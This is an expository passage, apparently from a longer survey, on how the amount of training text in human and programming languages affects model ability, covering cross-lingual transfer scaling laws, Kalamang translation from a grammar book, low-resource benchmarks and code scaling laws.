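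The training data contained more than 30 million translation pairs linking English with 44 other languages, including thousands for even the rarest. Only 0.34% of passages contained a pair. The pairs were good enough that a separate translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French ones scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number from a standard collection. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

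Languages with more text in the corpus also had more translated pairs (a correlation of 0.94), so the team could not tell from counts alone which of the two matters. To find out, it trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each, replacing one kind of text at a time with other text so that the total stayed the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

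| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translated pairs made up only 0.5% of the training text, but training without them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model lost much less. It could still translate into English after training on text that was supposedly all English, though only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text probably remained after filtering, as it had in RoBERTa's corpus, and many French or Spanish words resemble English ones.

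The ability to write in another language declined far more. The team scored translations out of English with chrF, which works like BLEU but compares short sequences of characters. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score for the same four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8 when it was trained only on English text.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar test on languages with plenty of text. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed languages, about 2% of the corpus, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Most of those documents mixed languages without translating anything, and restoring them raised the score only to 12.4. Restoring only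 the translations, such as dictionary entries and bilingual thesis abstracts, raised it to 20.2, though they made up about 0.3% of the corpus.

Without the bilingual documents, the model often failed to switch languages. When asked to translate into German, it wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Its German translations also lost details. In one, "his kids" became "his family".

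Scores on comprehension and reasoning tests hardly changed without the bilingual documents, which Shao and colleagues take as evidence that these abilities do not need bilingual text. Some of those scores were too close to chance to support this. On a test with two possible answers, for example, the German models scored about 52% with or without the documents. Better evidence comes from a test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another, where the score fell only from 30.4% to 27.5%.

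### Shared grammar after a million tokens

Models can show signs of a language's grammar long before they can translate it. In *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model on Dutch alone until the halfway point, then on an equal mix of Dutch and English.

They tested it with a method from psychology. English has two ways to say the same thing in "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and "the chef gives the swimmer a hat", and Dutch has a similar pair. People who have just read a sentence of one type are more likely to produce another of the same type, even in a different language. For the model, the team calculated

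share of "to" = P("to" version) / [P("to" version) + P(other version)]

where each P is the probability that the model gives to an English sentence after reading a Dutch one. If the share is higher after a Dutch sentence with the matching structure, the model is using something common to both grammars.

The effect first became statistically significant after 983,040 tokens of English. By then the model had processed about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, a closely related language, so this is not the amount of text it would need to learn English from nothing. A slight effect appeared before the English training began, possibly because the Dutch corpus contained some English.

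This test requires much less than translation or conversation. The researchers supplied both English sentences, and the model only had to assign them probabilities. To translate, a model also has to know the words, produce the right forms and stay in the right language. With a standard prompt and no examples, even the full PaLM's translations out of English were in the right language only 69% of the time. The share rose to 97% when the prompt gave the language's name in that language, such as "Français" instead of "French", so PaLM had evidently learned more than its results with the standard prompt showed.

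None of these experiments tested conversation, so they do not show how little text a model needs to hold one.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

A model can also use a language that is almost absent from its training text if the prompt contains enough information about it. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes a 2023 benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The benchmark provides a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then tests translation to and from English.

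For comparison, the benchmark's lead author, Garrett Tanzer, learned to translate Kalamang from scratch. Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and worked on the test over several weeks with the materials at hand. All the models in the original study did worse. In 2024, Google put the materials in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process very long inputs. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, Google concluded that the model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same materials.

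The human translations came from a single learner. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out further weaknesses. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and in Google's evaluation the same learner rated both the model's translations and their own.

Putting more of a grammar book in the prompt does not always improve a model's translations. Meta's *Llama 4* reports that Llama 4 Maverick's translations into Kalamang scored 54.0 chrF with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Its translations from Kalamang into English scored 46.4 with half the book and 46.7 with all of it.

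### Explanations or example sentences

A grammar book contains explanations and hundreds of example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two, gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words and word pairs.

| In the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
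| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples did better than the explanations with less than a quarter of the text. The whole book still had a 3.6-point advantage for translation into Kalamang, but it also contained more of the test words. The team found that the share of test words in a prompt predicted its score well, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond those extra words.

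Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more text. Prompts with five example sentences chosen for each word to be translated averaged only about 800 words, and they raised the score for translating into Kalamang to 38.9. A small translation model trained on the book's examples did about as well as Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, though not into English. In Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent, adding a whole grammar book lowered its scores in both directions.

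Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, showed that explanations can help under easier conditions. They created new languages by enciphering French and Latin, which hid the words but kept the grammar. GPT-4o-mini translated phrases such as "the new games", with all the necessary dictionary entries in the prompt. Some prompts also included the relevant grammar pages, and others only the example translations from those pages.

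When GPT-4o-mini reasoned before answering, it correctly translated 66% of simple plural phrases into invented languages if given grammar pages and 15% if given only examples. Its accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero when a phrase combined several rules. Training on similar problems raised its average accuracy across all phrase types from 9.5% to 62.9%, but it still got almost nothing right in the languages based on Latin, which the training had left out.

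The two studies scored translations differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Marmonier and colleagues gave credit almost only for exact matches, so a wrong ending usually counted as a failure. In the Kalamang test, a translation with the right words and wrong endings still earned most of the points. The inputs also differed, since GPT-4o-mini received only the pages it needed and Gemini received a whole book.

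Training can teach a model to use such material better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for languages other than Kalamang, and rewarded it for good translations. Its chrF score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. The trained model scored 16.9 with none of this material in the prompt, so it had mainly learned to use references. Versions trained and tested without the dictionary lost 8.4 points, while those without example sentences lost 7.3 and those without grammar passages lost 1.5.

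Some researchers now treat grammar books mainly as a source of example sentences. In *Mobilizing the Archive*, Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026) extracted translations from scanned grammars and dictionaries for 20 languages. Adding these to prompts raised translation scores by about 16 points into the low-resource languages and 7 points out of them. Generating new sentences from a grammar is less reliable. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports gains for Kalamang that averaged 2.0 points and reached 8.8 at best, but rarely any improvement for Mandan, a Native American language.

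The strongest models of late 2026 may make better use of grammatical explanations than the small or older models in most of these experiments. They are also harder to test fairly, because the Kalamang grammar is freely available online and may now be in their training text.

### Amount of text and ability

The table below shows roughly how much text different abilities took. The models, tests and years all differ, so the rows do not form a single curve. For Kalamang, the word counts include the English in the examples and explanations.

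| Text available | Model and year of study | Ability tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens of Basque in training | RoBERTa, 2022 | Labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on | 73%, below the 78% baseline |
| 16,000 words of Kalamang examples, about 800 in each prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | Translating into Kalamang | 38.9 chrF++, compared with 11.0 without them |
| 100,000-word Kalamang grammar in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | Translating into Kalamang | 34.4 chrF++ |
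| 1 million tokens of English, after 8 billion of Dutch | 124-million-parameter model, 2023 | Sensitivity to a shared sentence structure | First significant effect |
| 40 million tokens of Spanish in training | RoBERTa, 2022 | Labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on | 98%, above the 91% baseline |
| 550 million tokens of passages with translations, in 44 languages | 1-billion-parameter model, 2023 | Translating four major languages into English | 12.5 BLEU, compared with 5.1 without them |
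| 60 billion tokens each of English and one other language, without bilingual documents | 1.35-billion-parameter models, 2026 | Translating in both directions | 9.8 BLEU, compared with 22.3 with bilingual documents |

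## Training on many languages: what one language's text is worth to another

RoBERTa's good results in Catalan, probably helped by the Spanish in its corpus, suggest that text in one language can partly replace text in another. Several research groups have tried to measure how many tokens of one language it takes to replace one token of another.

### Small models for 252 languages

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models, the largest with about 45 million parameters. They first trained models on one language at a time, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens where that much text existed, and fitted a curve of performance against data for each language. They then added text in ten other languages and used the curve to estimate how much single-language data would give the same performance. If a model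 with 1 million tokens of a language plus the added text did as well as a model with 1.2 million tokens of that language alone, the added text was worth 200,000 tokens of that language.

Low-resource languages, those with little text available, gained from the foreign text, but only a little for the amount added. For a language with 1 million tokens of its own, adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages helped, in the best case, as much as adding 33% more text in the language itself. That is about 300 foreign tokens for each additional token in the language. With dissimilar languages, the gain was equivalent to 22% more text. Adding 10 million foreign tokens made essentially no difference, and adding a billion helped no more than adding 100 million.

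Adding a billion tokens of foreign text made models worse at languages that had a billion tokens of their own. It did as much damage as deleting 63% of the language's own text in the largest models, and 88% in the smallest. The rise in loss was smaller than these percentages suggest. Models this small improve little between 370 million tokens and a billion, so even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large number of tokens.

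### A scaling law with a term for other languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using web text in more than 400 languages. They kept the form of the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective amount of data for one target language:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(own text) + Σ τᵢ × S(text in language i) + τ_other × S(all other text)

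Each weight τ measures how much a token from another language is worth relative to one from the target language. The team gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in the training mixtures, and one shared weight to all the others. These three languages are often related to the target, but they don't have to be.

S reduces the value of repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, then S = D as long as D is no larger than U. Beyond that,

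S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

where λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. Suppose a language has 1 billion unique tokens, the model goes through them four times, and λ is 0.5. Then S = 1 + (1 − e^(−1.5))/0.5, or about 2.55 billion tokens, so the three repeats are worth about 1.55 billion new tokens. With this λ, no amount of repetition would bring S above 3 billion. If the corpus also contains 20 billion tokens of a related language with a weight of 0.1, these add 2 billion, for a total of 4.55 billion.

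The values of λ and the weight in this example are only illustrative, and the paper does not list fitted ones. It does give the other constants. For models trained on a single language, with a vocabulary built for that language, the fits are:

- English: L = 0.67 + 483/N^0.41 + 3,828/D^0.41
- Swahili: L = 0.00 + 62/N^0.26 + 247/D^0.26

With the Swahili constants, the last term is 1.13 for 1 billion tokens, 0.89 for 2.55 billion and 0.76 for 4.55 billion. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's because the team measured loss in a way that does not depend on the vocabulary. Help from other languages matters a great deal to Swahili, which has 770 million unique tokens in the corpus, compared with 2.8 trillion for English.

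The individual constants may be unreliable. An E of zero would mean that Swahili is perfectly predictable, which is impossible. The English exponent also rises from 0.41 to 0.63 when the team switches to a multilingual vocabulary, even though the training text is still English.

### Which languages help each other

To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models on half-and-half mixtures. Let d be the number of tokens a model needs to reach a certain loss in the target language when it trains on that language alone, and b the number it needs when half the text is in another language. Then

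transfer score = 2 − b/d

Suppose a model trained on one language alone needs 42 billion tokens, the reference point the team used, and a bilingual run needs 63 billion to reach the same level. The score is then +0.5. Half of the bilingual run's tokens, 31.5 billion, were in the target language, so the 31.5 billion foreign tokens replaced 10.5 billion native ones, and each was worth a third of a native token. If the bilingual run needs 84 billion tokens, the score is 0 because the foreign text didn't help, and if it needs more, the score is negative because the foreign text did harm.

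The team published scores for all 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but measured only 80 to 90 of them this way, among ten widely used languages. It estimated the rest using less computation. Starting from a model already trained on 420 languages, the researchers continued training on one language at a time and recorded how the loss changed in the others. They then trained a statistical model to estimate transfer scores from these changes. In cross-validation, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

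English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report in *ATLAS*, a shorter account of the work, that Norwegian gains mostly from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. Developers can download the scores as Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026).

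Sharing a script made the largest difference, followed by belonging to the same language family. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Both averages are negative, so two languages typically interfere with each other, even when they share a script.

Chang and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about which languages make good partners. In their low-resource models, similarity in syntax accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, and adding vocabulary overlap and geographic distance raised this only to 26%. The conclusions may differ because Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own fixed vocabulary, while ATLAS used one vocabulary of 64,000 tokens for all languages in its multilingual runs. With a common vocabulary, languages in the same script share many word pieces, so training on one directly trains pieces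 that the other also uses.

English text can help a model learn a language about as much as text in a related language does. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English helped about as much as Russian when the dominant language made up no more than half of the text. Russian was slightly better once its share reached 60% and the smaller languages had little text left. Using both worked best.

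If training on one language helps with another, the reverse may not be true. Across all pairs in ATLAS, the correlation between the score from language A to B and the score from B to A was −0.11, which is close to zero. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi, and for Russian and Vietnamese, differ greatly by direction.

Longpre and colleagues found strong interference between Urdu or Pashto and every other language they considered. However, the scores for these pairs are estimates from a statistical model fitted only to languages with much more text. The interference might also come from the quality of the Urdu and Pashto web pages rather than the languages themselves. For badly matched pairs in general, interference scores moved closer to zero as the number of model parameters grew.

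### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can eventually make it worse at each of them, because they compete for the same parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training on 4 to 50 languages in equal amounts and fitting

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, D is the number of tokens in each, and L∞ has the same meaning as E. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages increases the second term by about 8%, because the languages compete for parameters, and reduces the third by about 3%, because training on one language improves the model's performance in others. A larger N shrinks the whole second term, so a bigger model eases the curse, and more data also eases it, but by less.

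Longpre and Ebrahimi turn this into a rule for developers. To double the number of languages without performing worse in any of them, a model must be 1.18 times as large and train on 1.66 times as much text in total, so each language needs only 83% of its previous amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times tokens, so it rises to 1.96 times the original. Training a second model of the original size on the new languages would double the compute, so joint training saves only about 2%.

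The rule assumes that equal amounts of fresh text are available in every language. That is reasonable for German and Japanese but false for Swahili, where a model would have to train on the same 770 million tokens many times.

Foroutan and colleagues question whether the number of languages matters. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. When each language kept its natural share of the web text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. But the team added languages in order of size, so the last few hundred brought little text and could hardly have raised the loss much. When small languages got more than their natural share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in some other languages rose by up to 0.1. The researchers attribute these increases to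 limited model capacity and the poor quality of text in very small languages.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of a language's share of the corpus from the effect of its amount of text. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens in 30 languages, raising English above about 40% increased the loss in the other languages. When the team instead kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English on top, their loss barely changed even with English at 60% of the corpus, so the increase in the first setup came from cutting the other languages' text.

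Low-resource languages also benefit from starting with a model already trained on many others. In ATLAS, 2-billion-parameter models were trained on a trillion tokens of multilingual text and then on one language. They outperformed models trained on that language from scratch until the single-language training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The corpus has 7.9 billion unique tokens of Hindi, so a Hindi model trained from scratch would need at least 18 passes through them to catch up, and each pass would help less than the one before.

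### Predicting the loss on a new mixture

A multilingual scaling law is most useful if it can predict results for untried mixtures. Longpre and colleagues fitted several formulas to training runs with one language, two languages and a standard mix of 420, then predicted the loss for the other mixtures. They compared ATLAS with the Chinchilla law and a 2024 law by He and colleagues that uses the target language family's share of the mixture. The table gives R² averaged over eight languages, of which only Hindi and Swahili have much less text than the rest.

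| Formula | Random held-out runs | Held-out model sizes | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Law based on language families | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS with own-language text only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS with one weight for all foreign text | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Full ATLAS | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The negative values mean that a formula did worse than guessing the average. A formula that counted all foreign text together could predict randomly chosen runs and different model sizes, but not new mixtures, where it mattered which foreign languages the corpus contained.

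Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, treat the same problem in terms of shares. If Arabic makes up 10% of a 100-billion-token run, and the model predicts Arabic as well as one trained on 13 billion tokens of Arabic alone, then its effective share is 13%. They model the effective share as

r̃ = r + (Σ αⱼ × rⱼ) × (1 − e^(−ηr))

where r is the language's actual share, rⱼ is the share of another language j, αⱼ is how much that language helps, and η sets how quickly the help takes hold as r grows. If r is zero, the effective share is also zero, so the formula cannot describe a language with no text in the corpus, a limit the team acknowledges.

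In more than 300 runs, mostly with 1.2-billion-parameter models, text in other languages helped a language less both as the total amount of data grew and as that language's own share rose. A transfer weight measured on a small corpus will therefore overestimate how much text in other languages helps in a very large one.

The formula reached an R² of 0.98 to 0.99 for runs of 100 billion tokens and 0.94 to 0.96 when extended to a trillion. A version that ignored transfer reached only 0.65 to 0.77. The formula's higher R² does not necessarily mean it is better than ATLAS, which reached 0.82, because Guo and colleagues fitted separate constants for each set of languages, while ATLAS was tested on combinations missing from its fit.

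### A lower loss is not yet a better answer

All these formulas predict loss, not test scores, and models with nearly the same loss can score very differently. In Foroutan and colleagues' models with 25 additional languages, English loss was 2.678 with natural shares and 2.675 with boosted small languages, but the first model scored 50.1% on English benchmarks and the second 43.2%.

Guo and colleagues tested whether their forecasts led to better models. They used their formula to choose each language's share of the training text, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and compared it with models of the same size trained on other mixes. Their model scored about 1.85 points higher on average across a range of tasks, but it did not score highest on every task. On a Chinese exam-style test, it scored 33.7%, while a model trained on equal amounts of text from the 16 languages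 scored 34.8%.

### Frontier models in low-resource languages

On several tasks, large commercial models now perform almost as well in languages with little text as they do in English. For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had professional translators extend existing tests to 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table compares English scores with the average for eight low-resource languages: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. Mathematics and science scores are percentages of correct answers, and reading scores measure word overlap with the expected answer.

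| Model | Math, English | Math, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 96.0 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
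| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 24.5 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The small open model loses more than half its accuracy in mathematics, while the commercial models lose three or four points. This fits ATLAS's finding that competition between languages reduces performance less in larger models, although the commercial models' training data may also contain more text in these languages. GPT-5.6 Luna's reading scores are low largely because it paraphrased when it was told to use the exact words of the passage.

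The mathematics problems are at grade-school level, so a model can score near-perfectly in every language and still be weaker in some of them. *XLGoBench* (2026) varied the difficulty of algorithmic tasks. Models solved nearly all the simple versions, so these showed no gap between languages. Gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were largest for Tamil and Telugu. *XLGoBench* tentatively attributes this to the two languages' small share of the training data.

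Weakness in low-resource languages also shows more clearly in translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated text through a sequence of languages and back to the original, and a judge scored the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

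Models still do worse in other languages than in English when they carry out tasks or follow instructions. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages. When one success in three attempts was enough, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.7 overall in English and 73.6 in the other languages. Requiring success in all three attempts widened the gap from 9.1 points to 17.5, so the model could often complete a task in another language, but less reliably than in English. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that models followed checkable instructions better in English than in 14 Indian languages, though the gap was smaller for larger and more multilingual models.

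Researchers don't have access to the models' corpora, so to test how closely these gaps track the amount of text, they group languages by the digital resources known to exist for them. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models evidence in English or one of 16 other languages and asked questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.077 lower in the other languages than in English. The gap was generally larger for languages with fewer resources, though it varied among languages with similar resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score (0.489) but also the largest gap (0.101).

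Some of the remaining gap may come from difficulty using the language rather than missing skill. In DeepSEA, models given a problem in a language other than English did at least as well when they reasoned in English as when they reasoned in that language, and the benefit was greater for low-resource languages. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well either way. Apparently a model can learn to solve problems mostly from English text and apply that skill to a question in Lao, if it understands the question.

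A related language can also mislead a model. *Lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, and in several failed attempts at Ilocano mathematics problems, models started discussing physical health.

### Tokenizers and translated tests

The amount of text in a token varies by language and tokenizer. Han and colleagues found that the same content takes close to 7 times as many tokens in Lao as in English with GPT-5's tokenizer, and 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's. If both tokenizers split English into about the same number of tokens, a billion Lao tokens contain only about a third as much text for GPT-5 as for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing languages or models by token count without correcting for this would be misleading. Needing more tokens for the same text also makes a model slower and more expensive to use.

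Most of these tests use questions translated from English. Translation keeps the difficulty similar across languages, but translated sentences often retain traces of the English. Han and colleagues warn that this may favor models trained on a lot of translated text. A model could then score well on translated Khmer and do worse with what people in Cambodia write. Translation errors can instead make a model look weaker than it is.

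### Post-training in several languages

Foreign-language examples also help in post-training, which counts of pretraining data leave out. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran 220 experiments in which they further trained five pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or requests that require calling a piece of software. Each language in a mixture contributed the same examples in translation, 10,000 of them for mathematics.

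The table shows the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one other language to English-only training.

| Language of the test | Mathematics | Software calls |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Another language, absent from the training examples | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| English | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The examples were machine-translated, so a developer can get these gains without collecting new text. However, adding a language also doubled the number of training examples, and the team did not compare this with adding English paraphrases. Some of the gain in English may therefore come from seeing each problem in a second form rather than from the second language itself.

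Adding more languages to the training data helped low-resource languages most, while results in high-resource languages leveled off. For high-resource languages, training on six or nine other languages worked at least as well as training on English and the tested language itself. Low-resource languages depended more on their own examples. For them, training on nine other languages matched direct training in 62.5% of cases and never exceeded it.

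Only the smallest model showed signs of the curse of multilinguality. Its accuracy on software calls rose until the mixture had four or five languages, then fell slightly. The larger models kept their gains with up to ten languages.

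## Programming languages, from Python to those with almost no public code

Programmers have published more than 20 million projects in Python and only a few hundred in some newer languages. Skill in a programming language is easier to test than skill in a human language, because a computer can run the program and check its output. Most problems are also the same in every programming language, so if a model can sort a list in Python but not in a newer language, the failure must come from its lack of skill in that language rather than an inability to sort.

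### How much code a model needs

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of program code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. When they fitted the Chinchilla law to the final losses, they got

L = 0.219 + 534/N^0.485 + 76/D^0.298

For ordinary text, Besiroglu and colleagues found exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which mean that a model ten times as large removes 55% of the loss due to limited size, and ten times as much data removes 57% of the loss due to limited data. For code, the figures are 67% and 50%. Because the loss due to limited data shrinks more slowly for code, a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train on more data. According to the formula, the best number of tokens per parameter for code rises by about 70% with each tenfold increase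 in compute, while for ordinary text it barely changes.

The team checked this with three larger runs that used about the same amount of compute:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.3 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.3 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

Chinchilla used 20 training tokens per parameter. For code, 150 worked better and 424 was too many, though a poor choice of ratio raised the loss by less than 2%.

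Luo and colleagues suggest that code needs more data because it is repetitive. A model would learn the common patterns early and then need much more code to encounter new ones. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by training models on code with different amounts of repetition.

Ordinary text can partly make up for a shortage of code. In 234 further runs, the team replaced 30% or 70% of the training mixture with prose. This helped when there was little code but hurt at larger scales. Similarly, text in other languages helps a model learn a human language less once it has plenty of text in that language.

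### Differences between programming languages

Another paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Chinchilla law separately to seven programming languages, using 60 models for each. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained most from more data and larger models. Rust had notably smaller exponents and leveled off sooner. The loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The team's explanation is that C# and Java require code to follow a stricter form, which makes the next token easier to predict.

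The team also tested how training on one language affects performance in another. For each language, they compared two passes through 64 billion tokens of its code with one pass through the same code plus 64 billion tokens in another language. Adding C# lowered the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718, or about 20%. Adding TypeScript lowered the loss on JavaScript from 0.542 to 0.517, and JavaScript helped TypeScript by a similar amount. Adding Python helped other languages, but adding any language except Java slightly worsened results on Python.

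A gain in this test means that code in another language helped more than a second pass through the same code, which is an easier standard than helping as much as new code in the same language. The Java result may also be unusual. Java's loss was far higher than JavaScript's here, although Java was more predictable according to the fitted curves, so something about the Java data may have left more room for improvement.

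To choose how much of each language to include, Yang and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective amount:

D_eff = D × (1 + γ × Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × τᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two languages, τᵢⱼ is how much one helps the other, and γ sets the overall strength of transfer. If all the code is in one language, there are no pairs and D_eff equals D. The team used the fitted laws to give Python more tokens and Rust fewer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on average than one trained on equal amounts of each language. The formula gives one loss for the whole mixture, so it does not predict how well a model will write any particular language.

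The arrangement of the code can matter as much as the amount. When the team placed Python programs next to versions of the same programs in other languages, models became better at translating between pairs of languages they had never seen together, such as Java and Go. The effect on writing new programs was uneven, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the success rate rose from 15% to 32% in Java but fell from 34% to 26% in Python.

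### Two languages that were new to the models

All of these languages have billions of tokens of public code. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, studied Gleam and MoonBit, which had almost none when the models were trained. Gleam reached its first stable version in March 2024, and MoonBit's developers released its compiler that December. Both are general-purpose languages that share much with popular ones.

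The team translated three sets of programming problems so that models faced the same tasks in nine languages. Each prompt described a function and supplied its first line, and the model had to write the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows the average score of four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3) on MBPP, a set of mostly simple problems, and on McEval-Hard, a set of 227 harder problems.

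| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | MBPP | McEval-Hard | Range on McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 84% | 77% | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 72% | 71% | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 64% | 56% | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69% | 63% | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 62% | 49% | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 75% | 55% | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 60% | 36% | 28–52% |
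| Gleam | 2,900 | 11% | 0.5% | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 17% | 0.9% | about 1% |

Python has about 1,000 times as many repositories as Racket, and the average score on the hard problems is 40 points higher, a gain of about 13 points for each tenfold increase. Extending that trend to Gleam would give a score of about 24% based on its 2,900 repositories, or about 15% based on the 560 that existed before March 2024. The models scored 0.5% on Gleam, so the roughly log-linear pattern breaks down when there are very few repositories.

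One reason is that a single syntax error, such as a keyword the language does not have, stops a program from running, so partial knowledge of a language gets no credit. Syntax errors caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the better-known languages they usually caused less than a tenth of failures, although Java's wordy syntax raised its share to about 30%.

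Most of the few problems solved in the new languages required no knowledge specific to those languages. For example, one MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a cube, and the MoonBit answer, which multiplies the side by itself twice, is the same as in Java.

Similarity to popular languages matters too. The models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although R has almost twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. Low loss does not guarantee a high score. Yang and colleagues found Java easier to predict than Python, but the models compared on Lua and R wrote better Python than Java in 11 of 12 comparisons.

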